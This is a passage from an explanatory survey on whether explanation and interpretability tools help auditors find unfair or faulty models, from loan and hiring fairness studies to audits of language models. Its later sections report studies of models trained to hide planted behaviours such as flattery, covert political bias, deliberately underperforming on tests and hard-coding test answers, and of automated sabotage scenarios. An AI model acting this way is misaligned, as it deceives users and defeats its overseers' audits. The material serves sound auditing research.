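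The method also lists the reasons for a shift, using a linear approximation of the model. One rejected person's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the change. The listed contributions of sex, age and race account for only 21.5 points of that 38-point rise, so the auditor would do better to trust the two scores than the explanation.

Barach also changed every flagged decision to the outcome it would have had with the advantaged group's values. On the census data, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's rose from 0.078 to 0.449, and the ratio of non-white people's rate to white people's rose from 0.386 to 0.582. On records from the COMPAS risk score, the ratio of Black defendants' rate of low-risk ratings to white defendants' rose from 0.645 to 0.703. All three ratios remained below 0.8, so a large harm in rates remained after every flagged decision had been corrected. Barach attributes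 the remaining gaps to inputs such as education and working hours, which correlate with the protected attributes. The loan rule without the flag has the same problem.

### When explanations are worse for one group

Explanations can be less accurate for some groups than for others. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) imagine a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on details such as the hospital's name. Doctors would distrust the model if accurate explanations for men revealed this, but would accept its mistakes if misleading explanations for women listed fever or heart rate instead. The researchers tested six explanation methods on three data sets and found that gaps in quality between groups were more likely when the model was complex. The gaps were most prominent in how accurately explanations reflected the model and in how few inputs they included.

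In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often simple explanation models agreed with the original models they imitated. They used data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Agreement differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Training the explanation models to give more weight to poorly served groups reduced the gaps in some cases but did not eliminate them.

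They also proved that the gap between two groups' approval rates in the explanation model differs from the real gap by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors. Suppose the lender's new rule approves 30% of applicants from flagged districts and 60% from other districts. If an explanation model approves 40% from flagged districts and gets the other districts right, an auditor who relied on it would report a gap of 20 percentage points instead of 30. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so an explanation model could match the real gap and still be wrong about many people.

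Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, extended this research to language models. They applied six attribution methods to five models, the largest with about 355 million parameters, and scored the explanations on seven measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Some of the data were pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she".

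Of 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between male and female inputs. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least one-fifth of a standard deviation, which Dhaini and colleagues considered a considerable effect but is conventionally a small one. To rule out bias from earlier training data, they trained two models from scratch on the matched pairs alone. More than 80% of those runs still showed significant differences.

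The matched pairs came from a task in which the model had to identify the gender in a sentence, so gender determined the output. The differences were less frequent when gender mattered less to the task. Some of them favored women. In the models trained from scratch, explanations of the sentences about women scored better on two measures of faithfulness and one of complexity. The study is good evidence that average quality can hide differences between groups, but weaker evidence about how large those differences would be in an audit of lending or hiring.

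### The claimed benefits for fairness

Deck and colleagues collected 175 articles that made claims about explanations and fairness, and sorted the claims into seven types. The table pairs each type with one of the objections they discuss.

| Claimed benefit of explanations | Objection |
|---|---|
| They make AI fairer in general | Fairness has several meanings, and some conflict |
| They help people report unfairness | A low attribution for a protected attribute does not imply equal rates |
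| They help people find its source | The analysis depends on unstated assumptions about which differences are unfair |
| They help people reduce it | Removing differences between groups can favour patterns that fit the majority |
| They help people judge whether a system is fair | A company can hide unfairness behind misleading explanations |
| They make a system seem fairer | People may see it as less fair once they understand its bias |
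| They help people apply their own idea of fairness | Misleading explanations can lead people to accept bad advice or reject good advice |

They advise anyone making such a claim to specify the explanation method, the kind of fairness, how the method is supposed to help and who benefits. They also cite arguments that auditors do not need explanations when a regulator is concerned with how outcomes are distributed. Their survey covers researchers' claims, so it does not measure how often explanations help in practice.

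Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that explainability strongly supports fairness. One of its examples is a study in which LIME showed that models predicting whether young offenders would reoffend relied largely on static variables, which are facts about a person that do not change. The paper calls the explanations essential to revealing the models' bias. The explanations give an auditor good reason to investigate those variables, but a model's reliance on them does not by itself establish that any group fared worse.

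Deck, Schomäcker and Speith (2024) followed the critique with a more constructive paper, *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness*. They identify eight goals related to fairness, place them at different stages of an AI system's development and use, and discuss how explanations could help with each. Specifying these goals answers the complaint about vagueness, but an auditor would still need evidence that a particular method achieves its goal.

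The best argument for explanations is that equal outcomes can hide unequal treatment. Ferrara (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026) notes that a model may favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so the effects cancel out. Ferrara and colleagues propose an "Equal Treatment Inspector", a classifier that tries to predict people's protected attribute from the SHAP values for the model's decisions about them. If the classifier does better than chance, they conclude that the model treats the groups differently.

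This test can detect differences that approval rates miss, but it may also flag a rule that is the same for everyone. Suppose minority applicants have an average income of 40 and an average debt of 10, while other applicants average 50 and 20. If income minus debt has the same distribution in both groups, the lender's new rule approves them at equal rates. With equal numbers in each group, the average minority applicant gets −5 for income and +5 for debt, and the average applicant from the other group gets the reverse. The inspector could tell the groups apart from these credits, even though changing an applicant's ethnicity or district would never change the decision. The auditor would still have to argue that judging both groups by income and debt was unfair.

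## Whether people find faults better when shown explanations

An accurate and relevant explanation helps an audit only if the auditor notices what it reveals. Researchers can test this by giving people a model with a planted flaw, showing some of them explanations and the rest only the model's outputs, and comparing how well each group finds the flaw. Few studies do all of this. Many instead measure people's satisfaction with an explanation or their trust in the model, neither of which shows whether they found a fault.

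### Faults that the auditor does not suspect

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. Nobody has told the engineer that the model relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images. This is a spurious correlation, because the tag predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

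To find out whether explanations would reveal such a fault, they planted some. They trained models to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, after adding a hospital tag to every training image of a child in the pre-puberty class. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background. They then checked that each model had learned the shortcut by computing

$$\Pr\bigl[\text{answer is "pre-puberty" with the tag}\mid\text{answer was something else without it}\bigr].$$

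They counted a model as faulty if this probability was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every planted signal and every class.

The study tested three kinds of explanation. Saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images, highlight the areas that contributed most to the output. Concept scores measure how strongly a class prediction depends on a concept the user defines with example images, such as a wrist bone or a tag. The third method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

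Saliency maps did fairly well on images that contained the tag. An ideal map would highlight only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the maps for faulty bone-age models had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to that ideal. With the blurred background, similarity fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. The maps also produced false alarms, since even sound models, which did not use the tag, had maps with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map for a faulty model.

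An auditor who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without it, where no map can highlight it. The maps from faulty and sound models differed on such images, but an auditor usually has no sound copy of the model for comparison. Concept scores have a similar limitation, because the auditor has to think of testing for a tag. The scores for ordinary medical concepts looked much the same whether or not the model was faulty.

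Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge models that identify dog breeds. They warned a randomly chosen group, but not the others, about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
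|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who were not warned gave the faulty model a 3 if they saw explanations and a 4 if they saw only predictions. The explanations seem to have made them more doubtful, but Adebayo and colleagues do not count a 3, the middle of the scale, as a rejection. People who saw influential training images were just as doubtful about the sound model. Among people who were warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. Those who saw no explanation still gave it a 4, so the warning had no effect by itself.

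An auditor who already suspects the tag can use a simpler test, which is to paste it onto some images and see whether the model's answers change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to confirm that their own models were faulty, and it needs only black-box access. Explanations would therefore be most valuable for finding faults that nobody suspects, but they helped least with those.

The result may not carry over fully to models that use tables of data. The loan rule has three named inputs, so a SHAP explanation shows the auditor the words "district flag" even if the auditor had not thought of it, whereas a blurred background has no such label. But a table with hundreds of columns, some with names that mean nothing to an outsider, would be harder to read.

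Later work has not settled the question. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations after all, and proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on how well they do this. A good score would mean that an explanation contains a trace of the fault, but a person would still have to recognise it. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) tested whether explanations helped people familiar with machine learning to choose between models and predict a model's behaviour when the fault was mislabelled data. It found no evidence that saliency maps helped, though the sample was too small to detect a slight improvement.

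### Readable models and large mistakes

Rudin's alternative to post-hoc explanations is a model that people can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had already tested whether reading a model helps people catch its mistakes. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw the model's weights, while others saw a black box. The model used either two inputs or eight.

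The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers therefore ended the test with an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model predicted far too high a price. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not, and they also made larger errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had no model did better on that real apartment than either group.

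Seeing the weights helped people predict the model's output, but only when the model had just two inputs. Although these people understood the model better, they corrected it less. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had similar results.

The other two experiments point to a reason. When participants had to estimate every price before they saw the model, those shown the weights corrected its mistakes better than those shown them in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people had been too busy with the model's details to notice the unusual apartment.

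The participants were members of the public guessing prices, and an auditor would have more time and a stronger reason to look for mistakes. The remedy is easy enough for auditors to use anyway. They can pick out unusual cases and decide the right answer for each before looking at the model or its explanations.

### A dashboard that displays bias

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to an audit, using their FairAware dashboard, which shows how an algorithm that suggests job vacancies treats different groups of candidates. They generated 10,000 candidates and built in disparities that human resources staff had described in interviews. Women and people aged 54 or over had two fewer skills on average, women were more likely to have an employment gap, and people who did not speak the local language were slightly less likely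 to have higher qualifications.

For each group, the dashboard shows four measures and an overall fairness score. Two measures compare how often the group receives a suggestion with the average rate, or with the rate for the most favoured group. The third is the share of similar candidates who got the same result. The fourth is the share of candidates whose result would change if an attribute such as gender were different. All four come from the algorithm's outputs. The closest thing to an explanation is a graph on a separate page, which shows how the candidates' attributes relate to each other and to the score that decides a match.

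The participants were 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Each chose the attribute they considered most important and named the group that faced the most bias on that attribute. Forty-two of the 70 answered correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming an attribute such as gender instead of a group such as women. The remaining 14 were wrong, but only four picked the wrong group, and most of the others gave answers that were too vague.

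That result is encouraging for a first session, although the dashboard did much of the searching, since its main page opens with the three groups that experience the most bias. Participants examined one attribute of their own choice, so the study does not show how many would have found all the planted disparities. Nobody searched without the dashboard, so the study also cannot show whether it helped people find more disparities.

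Participants' median score on a test of how the dashboard's measures worked was 39.6% before they used it and 43.2% after. Neither score predicted who would find the right group, but the time spent on the task did. Verheyden and colleagues explain that people could see at a glance which group scored worst without knowing what the score meant. This is enough to report a problem, but an auditor who has to defend the choice of measure or suggest a repair needs to know more.

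Participants had more trouble identifying causes. When asked which other attributes might have contributed to the bias, only ten used the page built for that purpose. Researchers can easily overestimate how closely people study such material. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that the research team had assumed participants would read every explanation in detail, but the data showed otherwise.

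### Finding the fault, feeling informed and trusting the system

An auditor who reads the lender's SHAP table might spot the deduction for the district, feel well informed about the rule, or trust the lender more for having supplied the table. The auditor could easily feel informed and trust the lender more without spotting the deduction. When studies report that an explanation "worked", the word does not always refer to the same outcome.

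In the FairAware study, people's sense of how well they understood the dashboard correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26). It correlated more strongly with how comfortable they already were with fairness measures (0.51), which had no clear relation to their test scores. Seven people named the page on causes most helpful, but only two of them had used it for the task about causes, and two others could not read its graph correctly.

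In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) measured trust and bias detection in the same experiment. They built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. Because most candidates in the data passed, the model is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

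Researchers divided 83 people into three groups and showed each person eight candidates with the model's predictions. The first group saw little else, the second also saw statistics on the model's accuracy, and the third saw those statistics along with charts comparing the candidate with others and profiles of similar candidates. All of this was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. For instance, the profiles gave the similar candidates' real exam results but not the model's predictions for them.

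The people who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They were more satisfied with the explanation, and their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the people who saw the least. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in each of the other two groups. Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing.

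Correll and colleagues chose the material to be useless for judging fairness, so their experiment is not evidence against a faithful explanation that names race as the reason. It shows what a company could achieve with a long and accurate report that leaves out the one fact that matters, and why an auditor should not take users' satisfaction with an explanation as evidence that the system is fair. The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker than the evidence on trust, because only one of the four ratings, the one about race, differed significantly between groups.

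Explanations can also increase trust without improving performance when the system is good. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but produced no significant further gain in accuracy.

### Where explanations have helped

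Some studies have found improvements. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later experiment with 76 dermatologists, found that explanations raised average accuracy from 79.9% with AI support alone to 82.7%. Accuracy here is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless marks that the doctors classified correctly. With explanations, 34 doctors improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The experiment made the right comparison, testing the same doctors with the same kind of AI support, with and without explanations, but it measured how well they detected a disease rather than a faulty model.

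*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on judging models, reviewing 68 experiments with saliency maps. In some, people classified images with the AI's help. In others, they judged the AI, for example by predicting its answer, saying whether it was right, or detecting a bias. Saliency maps helped more often when people were judging the AI, and then usually when the AI was wrong. Müller cites experiments by Alipour and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues in which the maps helped only with incorrect predictions.

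This is the best support for the fourth premise, since an auditor's job is to judge the AI and find its faults, but the support is limited. Müller found that experiments with no effect, or a harmful one, were quite common, and that some people accepted wrong predictions more readily when they came with a map. Recognising one wrong answer is also easier than recognising a pattern of unfair ones, because an auditor can often check a single image by looking at it.

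Results also depend heavily on the comparison group. Measuring what explanations add requires comparing people who have the AI and its explanations with people who have only the AI. Müller describes an earlier review by Schemmer and colleagues in which people who had both did better than people working alone, but no better than people who had only the AI.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole on their own, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a display of the AI's ethnic bias. To separate the participants' own prejudice from differences in the data, the researchers assigned each criminal history to both men and women and to both Black and white candidates. With the display, people's decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex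 bias than when they decided alone, but the improvement over recommendations alone was marginal.

Daish and colleagues show that a warning about bias may lead people to decide more fairly. Their display told participants how biased the AI supposedly was, but the figures came from a random number generator, so participants had no real fault to find. In an audit, someone would first have to discover the bias that the warning describes.

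### What working auditors use

Most of these experiments tested members of the public, and professionals might make better use of explanations. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 35 people who carry out audits or build audit tools, and catalogues 390 tools. Of these, 116 analyse a system's performance, including 63 for accuracy, 33 for explainability and 27 for fairness. The explainability tools help auditors explain a model's behaviour or search its training data.

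SHAP was the most popular of the performance tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This is weak evidence about auditing, because developers also use SHAP to debug their own models. In a survey of 152 auditors by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, cited by Ojewale and colleagues, 62% used existing tools, but the examples given are fairness toolkits.

Several interviewees doubted the methods. One auditor at a start-up was "still not convinced of the validity" of some tools for monitoring and validation. A government auditor pointed out that varying a model's inputs at will can produce combinations that no real user would have, a problem that also affects LIME. Another auditor wanted guidance that covered explainability alongside privacy and transparency, and saw explainability as a quality to check in the system rather than a way to find harm.

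A journalist interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues preferred to work from outside and analyse outputs, because "the outputs are the real-life impact". The team recruited largely through their own professional networks and did not set out to measure how often auditors use each method, so the interviews show that some auditors manage without explanations, but not how many.

The auditors had fewer tools for deciding what to look for. Only 43 of the 390 tools, such as incident databases and schemes that reward outsiders for reporting faults, were for discovering harms. The auditors wanted to involve the people a system affects, who may have noticed harms an auditor would not think of. Those people can suggest what fault to suspect, which participants in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment mostly failed to work out from explanations. The auditor can then test for that fault in the system's outputs.

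## Whether interpretability tools help auditors of language models

The loan rule has three inputs for an auditor to vary, but a language model accepts any text, and a harmful behaviour may appear only with texts that nobody thinks of sending. Casper and colleagues expected white-box access to help for this reason, but did not count the faults that auditors found with it. Researchers have since begun to measure the benefit, using behaviours whose nature or cause they can check, often ones they have planted. They compare an auditor's success with and without a tool that reads the model's internal activity. The difference is called the tool's uplift, and in most of the 2026 tests described below it was small, zero or negative.

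### What the tools give an auditor

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each token, every layer produces an activation, a long list of numbers that later layers use. People can't tell what these numbers mean by looking at them, so researchers have built tools that turn them into words or scores.

Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a language model that reads each application as a short letter and answers "approve" or "refuse". An auditor with white-box access wants to know whether the applicant's district affects the answer.

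The *logit lens* takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it into the words the model would produce if it had to answer at that point. The auditor might see "refuse" become likely soon after the address. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation $h$ as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx\sum_i a_i\,d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern called a feature, and nearly all of the strengths $a_i$ are zero. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. The auditor might find that a feature labelled "poor neighbourhoods" is active at the address.

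An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so the auditor can ask what the lender's model has inferred about the applicant. A *natural language autoencoder* needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of the model to describe an activation in a short text and another copy to rebuild the activation from the text alone. If $R(z)$ is the activation rebuilt from the text $z$, the training minimises the average of

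$$\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2.$$

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains why the method judges a description of an activation by how well the activation can be rebuilt from it. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check the description directly. A description can do well on this measure and still contain false details. When the model reads a passage about a historical dynasty, for instance, the description might name a king whom the passage never mentions.

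Gradient attribution measures influence by computing how much a small change to each part of the letter would shift the model's preference for "approve" over "refuse". A high score for the address suggests that the district affects the answer. The "poor neighbourhoods" feature shows only that the model represents what kind of district it is, not that this affects the answer.

### Human teams and an AI auditor

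In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people who do not know what the behaviour is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In one, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, and three of the teams found it. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the game.

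Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, because an agent can repeat an investigation as often as needed. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. Some flatter every user. Others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally, or subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. The models rarely disclose these behaviours.

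Each behaviour has four models. Two learned it from documents that describe it, and two from conversations that show it. Within each pair, one model resists questioning more strongly than the other.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it listed ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if another language model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of every target model in every set-up.

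With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. An auxiliary language model wrote varied openings, the target model continued each one as plain text instead of replying as an assistant, and the agent read all the results. Two similar tools, in which the target wrote the user's next message or finished a reply the tool had begun, reached 53.2% and 51.6% respectively. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same three techniques, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, about the same as with chat alone. The improvement therefore came from supplying varied inputs automatically.

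These tools count as black-box because they use only text, but they aren't available in an ordinary chat window, so an outside auditor might still have to ask the company for a less restricted way to query the model.

The five white-box set-ups were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering, which add a pattern to the activations and show how the answer changes. The table compares the five set-ups' average success with that of chat alone.

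| How the model learned the behaviour | Resistance to questioning | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Lower | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From conversations | Lower | Less than 1 percentage point |
| From documents | Higher | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| From conversations | Higher | Down 3.8 percentage points |

White-box tools clearly helped the agent only on the easiest group, and on the two more resistant groups it did worse with them than without them. Results also varied widely between tools. Activation oracles and one kind of steering each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, while steering towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%.

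The best black-box tool's overall success rate of 58.0% also conceals wide variation between groups of models. The tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups that had learned from documents, perhaps because continuing a plain text resembles the way those models were trained. The overall rate implies an average of about 31% on the other two groups. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none gained more than 2.1 percentage points.

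White-box tools sometimes helped the agent find a behaviour. Some of the models are sceptical of AI regulation, but only when they discuss specific laws. On the less resistant model that had learned this from documents, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to question the model about AI policy until the bias showed. The agent found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with the models that praise Anthropic's researchers. One black-box tool had those models write users' messages, and they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two less resistant models and in 14 on the other.

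None of these percentages is the chance that a finding is correct, because the agent had ten guesses and every model had something to find. The experiment therefore does not measure false alarms on sound models, which Liu and Yang's clinical audits suggest could be the bigger problem. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 of the less resistant models, which may explain part of the gap between the easier and harder groups.

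### Why useful evidence goes unused

Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools did well at revealing clues to the planted behaviour but did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

The agent often hardly used the tool. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have said anyway, which revealed nothing new.

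Tools also distracted the agent from methods that worked. One set-up provided transcripts and summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. Most of these conversations put the target in situations where it could commit serious sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Steering the target towards honesty was worse, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed up on these confessions.

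The agent sometimes had the right evidence but did not think of the right explanation. Some models cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. For these models, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tried an impossible problem. The same thing happened with black-box tools. Petri's summaries correctly described a model that grows more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent reported sycophancy.

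People in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment had the same difficulty with faults they did not already suspect. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. But they had to filter the output of the sparse autoencoders and activation oracles in several stages before the agent could use it. An auditor who receives raw activations from a company should therefore expect to do a lot of work before learning anything from them.

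### What a model's own explanation leaves to find

An auditor might not need a white-box tool if the model truthfully explains its behaviour when asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando* that many evaluations ignore this possibility. If questioning alone would have revealed a behaviour, a white-box tool that also reveals it adds nothing.

To control for this, they trained 720 copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a particular car. Every input lists ten named facts, and each copy follows its own decision tree, which uses one to four of those facts. A third of the copies give true reasons for their decisions. Another third give confident false reasons that name only facts the tree does not use, and the rest had no training in giving reasons.

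The auditor was GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI. It received ten random inputs with the target's decisions. In some audits it also received the target's own reasons, and in others it received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten inputs. It then wrote down the rule the target appeared to follow, and a second language model applied that rule to the remaining 90 inputs. The table gives the share of those 90 decisions that the rules predicted correctly.

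| Information beyond the ten decisions | No training in reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The target's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

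When the target model gave true reasons, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When it gave false reasons or had not been trained to give reasons, the two gradient-based methods, relevance patching and plain gradients, added about 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing, which follows how features affect one another, gave no reliable improvement. Each average has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so the smaller gains are only modest evidence that the gradient-based methods help.

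An auditor checking whether a lender discriminates by using the district needs to identify which facts the lender's rule uses, not just predict its decisions. The gradient methods did much better at this than at prediction. Zhong and colleagues scored how well the facts in each guessed rule matched those in the real one, penalising both omissions and wrong inclusions. Among the targets with no training in reasons, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. For trees that used four facts, the score rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but predictions hardly improved because the auditor still did not know the thresholds at which each fact mattered.

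Zhong and colleagues also investigated why the other tools failed. For 80 of the car-buying models, they computed how strongly each tool's scores depended on which fact it was scoring and on whether that fact was in the rule. Whether the fact was in the rule explained an additional 55.5% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, 19.0% for plain gradients, and at most 2.3% for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder. Which fact was being scored explained 46.8% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. An auditor using such a tool might see a strong signal for "district" in every model that reads addresses, including those that ignore the district.

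Another black-box auditor in the study used only the target's ten decisions and the fact that the target followed a decision tree. It searched for trees that fitted those decisions and took a majority vote among them. It correctly predicted 77.1% of decisions for targets not trained on reasons and 78.5% for those trained on false reasons, close to relevance patching's results. Knowing a model's type can help auditors about as much as examining its internals, as Yadav and colleagues' one-query result also suggests.

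The auditors in this study could not choose their ten inputs, whereas a real auditor could change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changes, as with the loan applications. Relevance patching had its largest advantage, about 10 points of accuracy, when the auditor saw only three decisions. The advantage shrank as the auditor saw more decisions, so the method's value depends partly on how many queries the auditor can make. Claude Code, an AI programming agent, spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor's use of the tools, but raised accuracy by only 1 or 2 points over relevance patching.

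### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues proved a general limit on how much a white-box tool can improve predictions. Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If the auditor makes the best possible use of everything available, then

$$\text{gain in accuracy}\leq\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

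Here $I$ is the information that the tool's output carries about the decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from $D$, $V$ and $X$. It is measured in nats. The result of a fair coin toss carries $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, nats.

A short argument leads to this limit. Suppose the auditor thinks the model will say yes with probability $p$ before seeing the tool's output and $q$ afterwards. The best guess is right with probability $\max(p,1-p)$ before and $\max(q,1-q)$ after, and these cannot differ by more than $|q-p|$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

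$$|q-p|\leq\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)},$$

where KL measures how far the auditor's belief has moved. Averaged over everything the tool might output, KL equals $I$. Since the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, the limit follows.

If a tool adds 0.02 nats of information, it can raise the auditor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.10$, or 10 percentage points. A tool can come very close to this limit. Suppose the auditor initially puts the probability of a yes at 50%, and the tool moves it to 60% half the time and to 40% the other half. The auditor's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, and the tool adds almost exactly 0.02 nats.

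A tool can also give an auditor information without improving accuracy. Suppose the auditor is already 90% sure that the answer is yes, and the tool moves this to 95% or 85% equally often. The tool has added about 0.014 nats of information, and the limit would allow accuracy to rise by up to 8.5 percentage points. Accuracy stays the same, however, because the auditor predicts yes in every case.

If the model's own explanation already contains the whole rule, $I$ is close to zero and no tool can help a perfect auditor. A tool that only presents known facts more clearly adds no information in this sense, but it could still help a real auditor who had overlooked them. The limit concerns predicting decisions, so it does not apply directly to the agent in *AuditBench*, whose task was to name a behaviour.

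### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to read from a model's activations. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies odd behaviours that models show without special training. Its automated procedure, CHIVE, sends a model prompts taken mostly from real conversations and collects 30 responses to each. An AI investigator picks out surprising behaviour, then edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

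One prompt asked Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to explain a program that contained this formula for a random number:

$$\lfloor \text{random}\times\text{max}\rfloor+\text{min}.$$

With max set to 10 and min to 2, the result is a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator changed only the names of the two parameters, to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. Gemma had evidently relied on what the names suggested instead of doing the arithmetic.

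This is a paired test, like the two loan applications, and it needed only black-box access. A full investigation of this kind cost one to two dollars in model fees.

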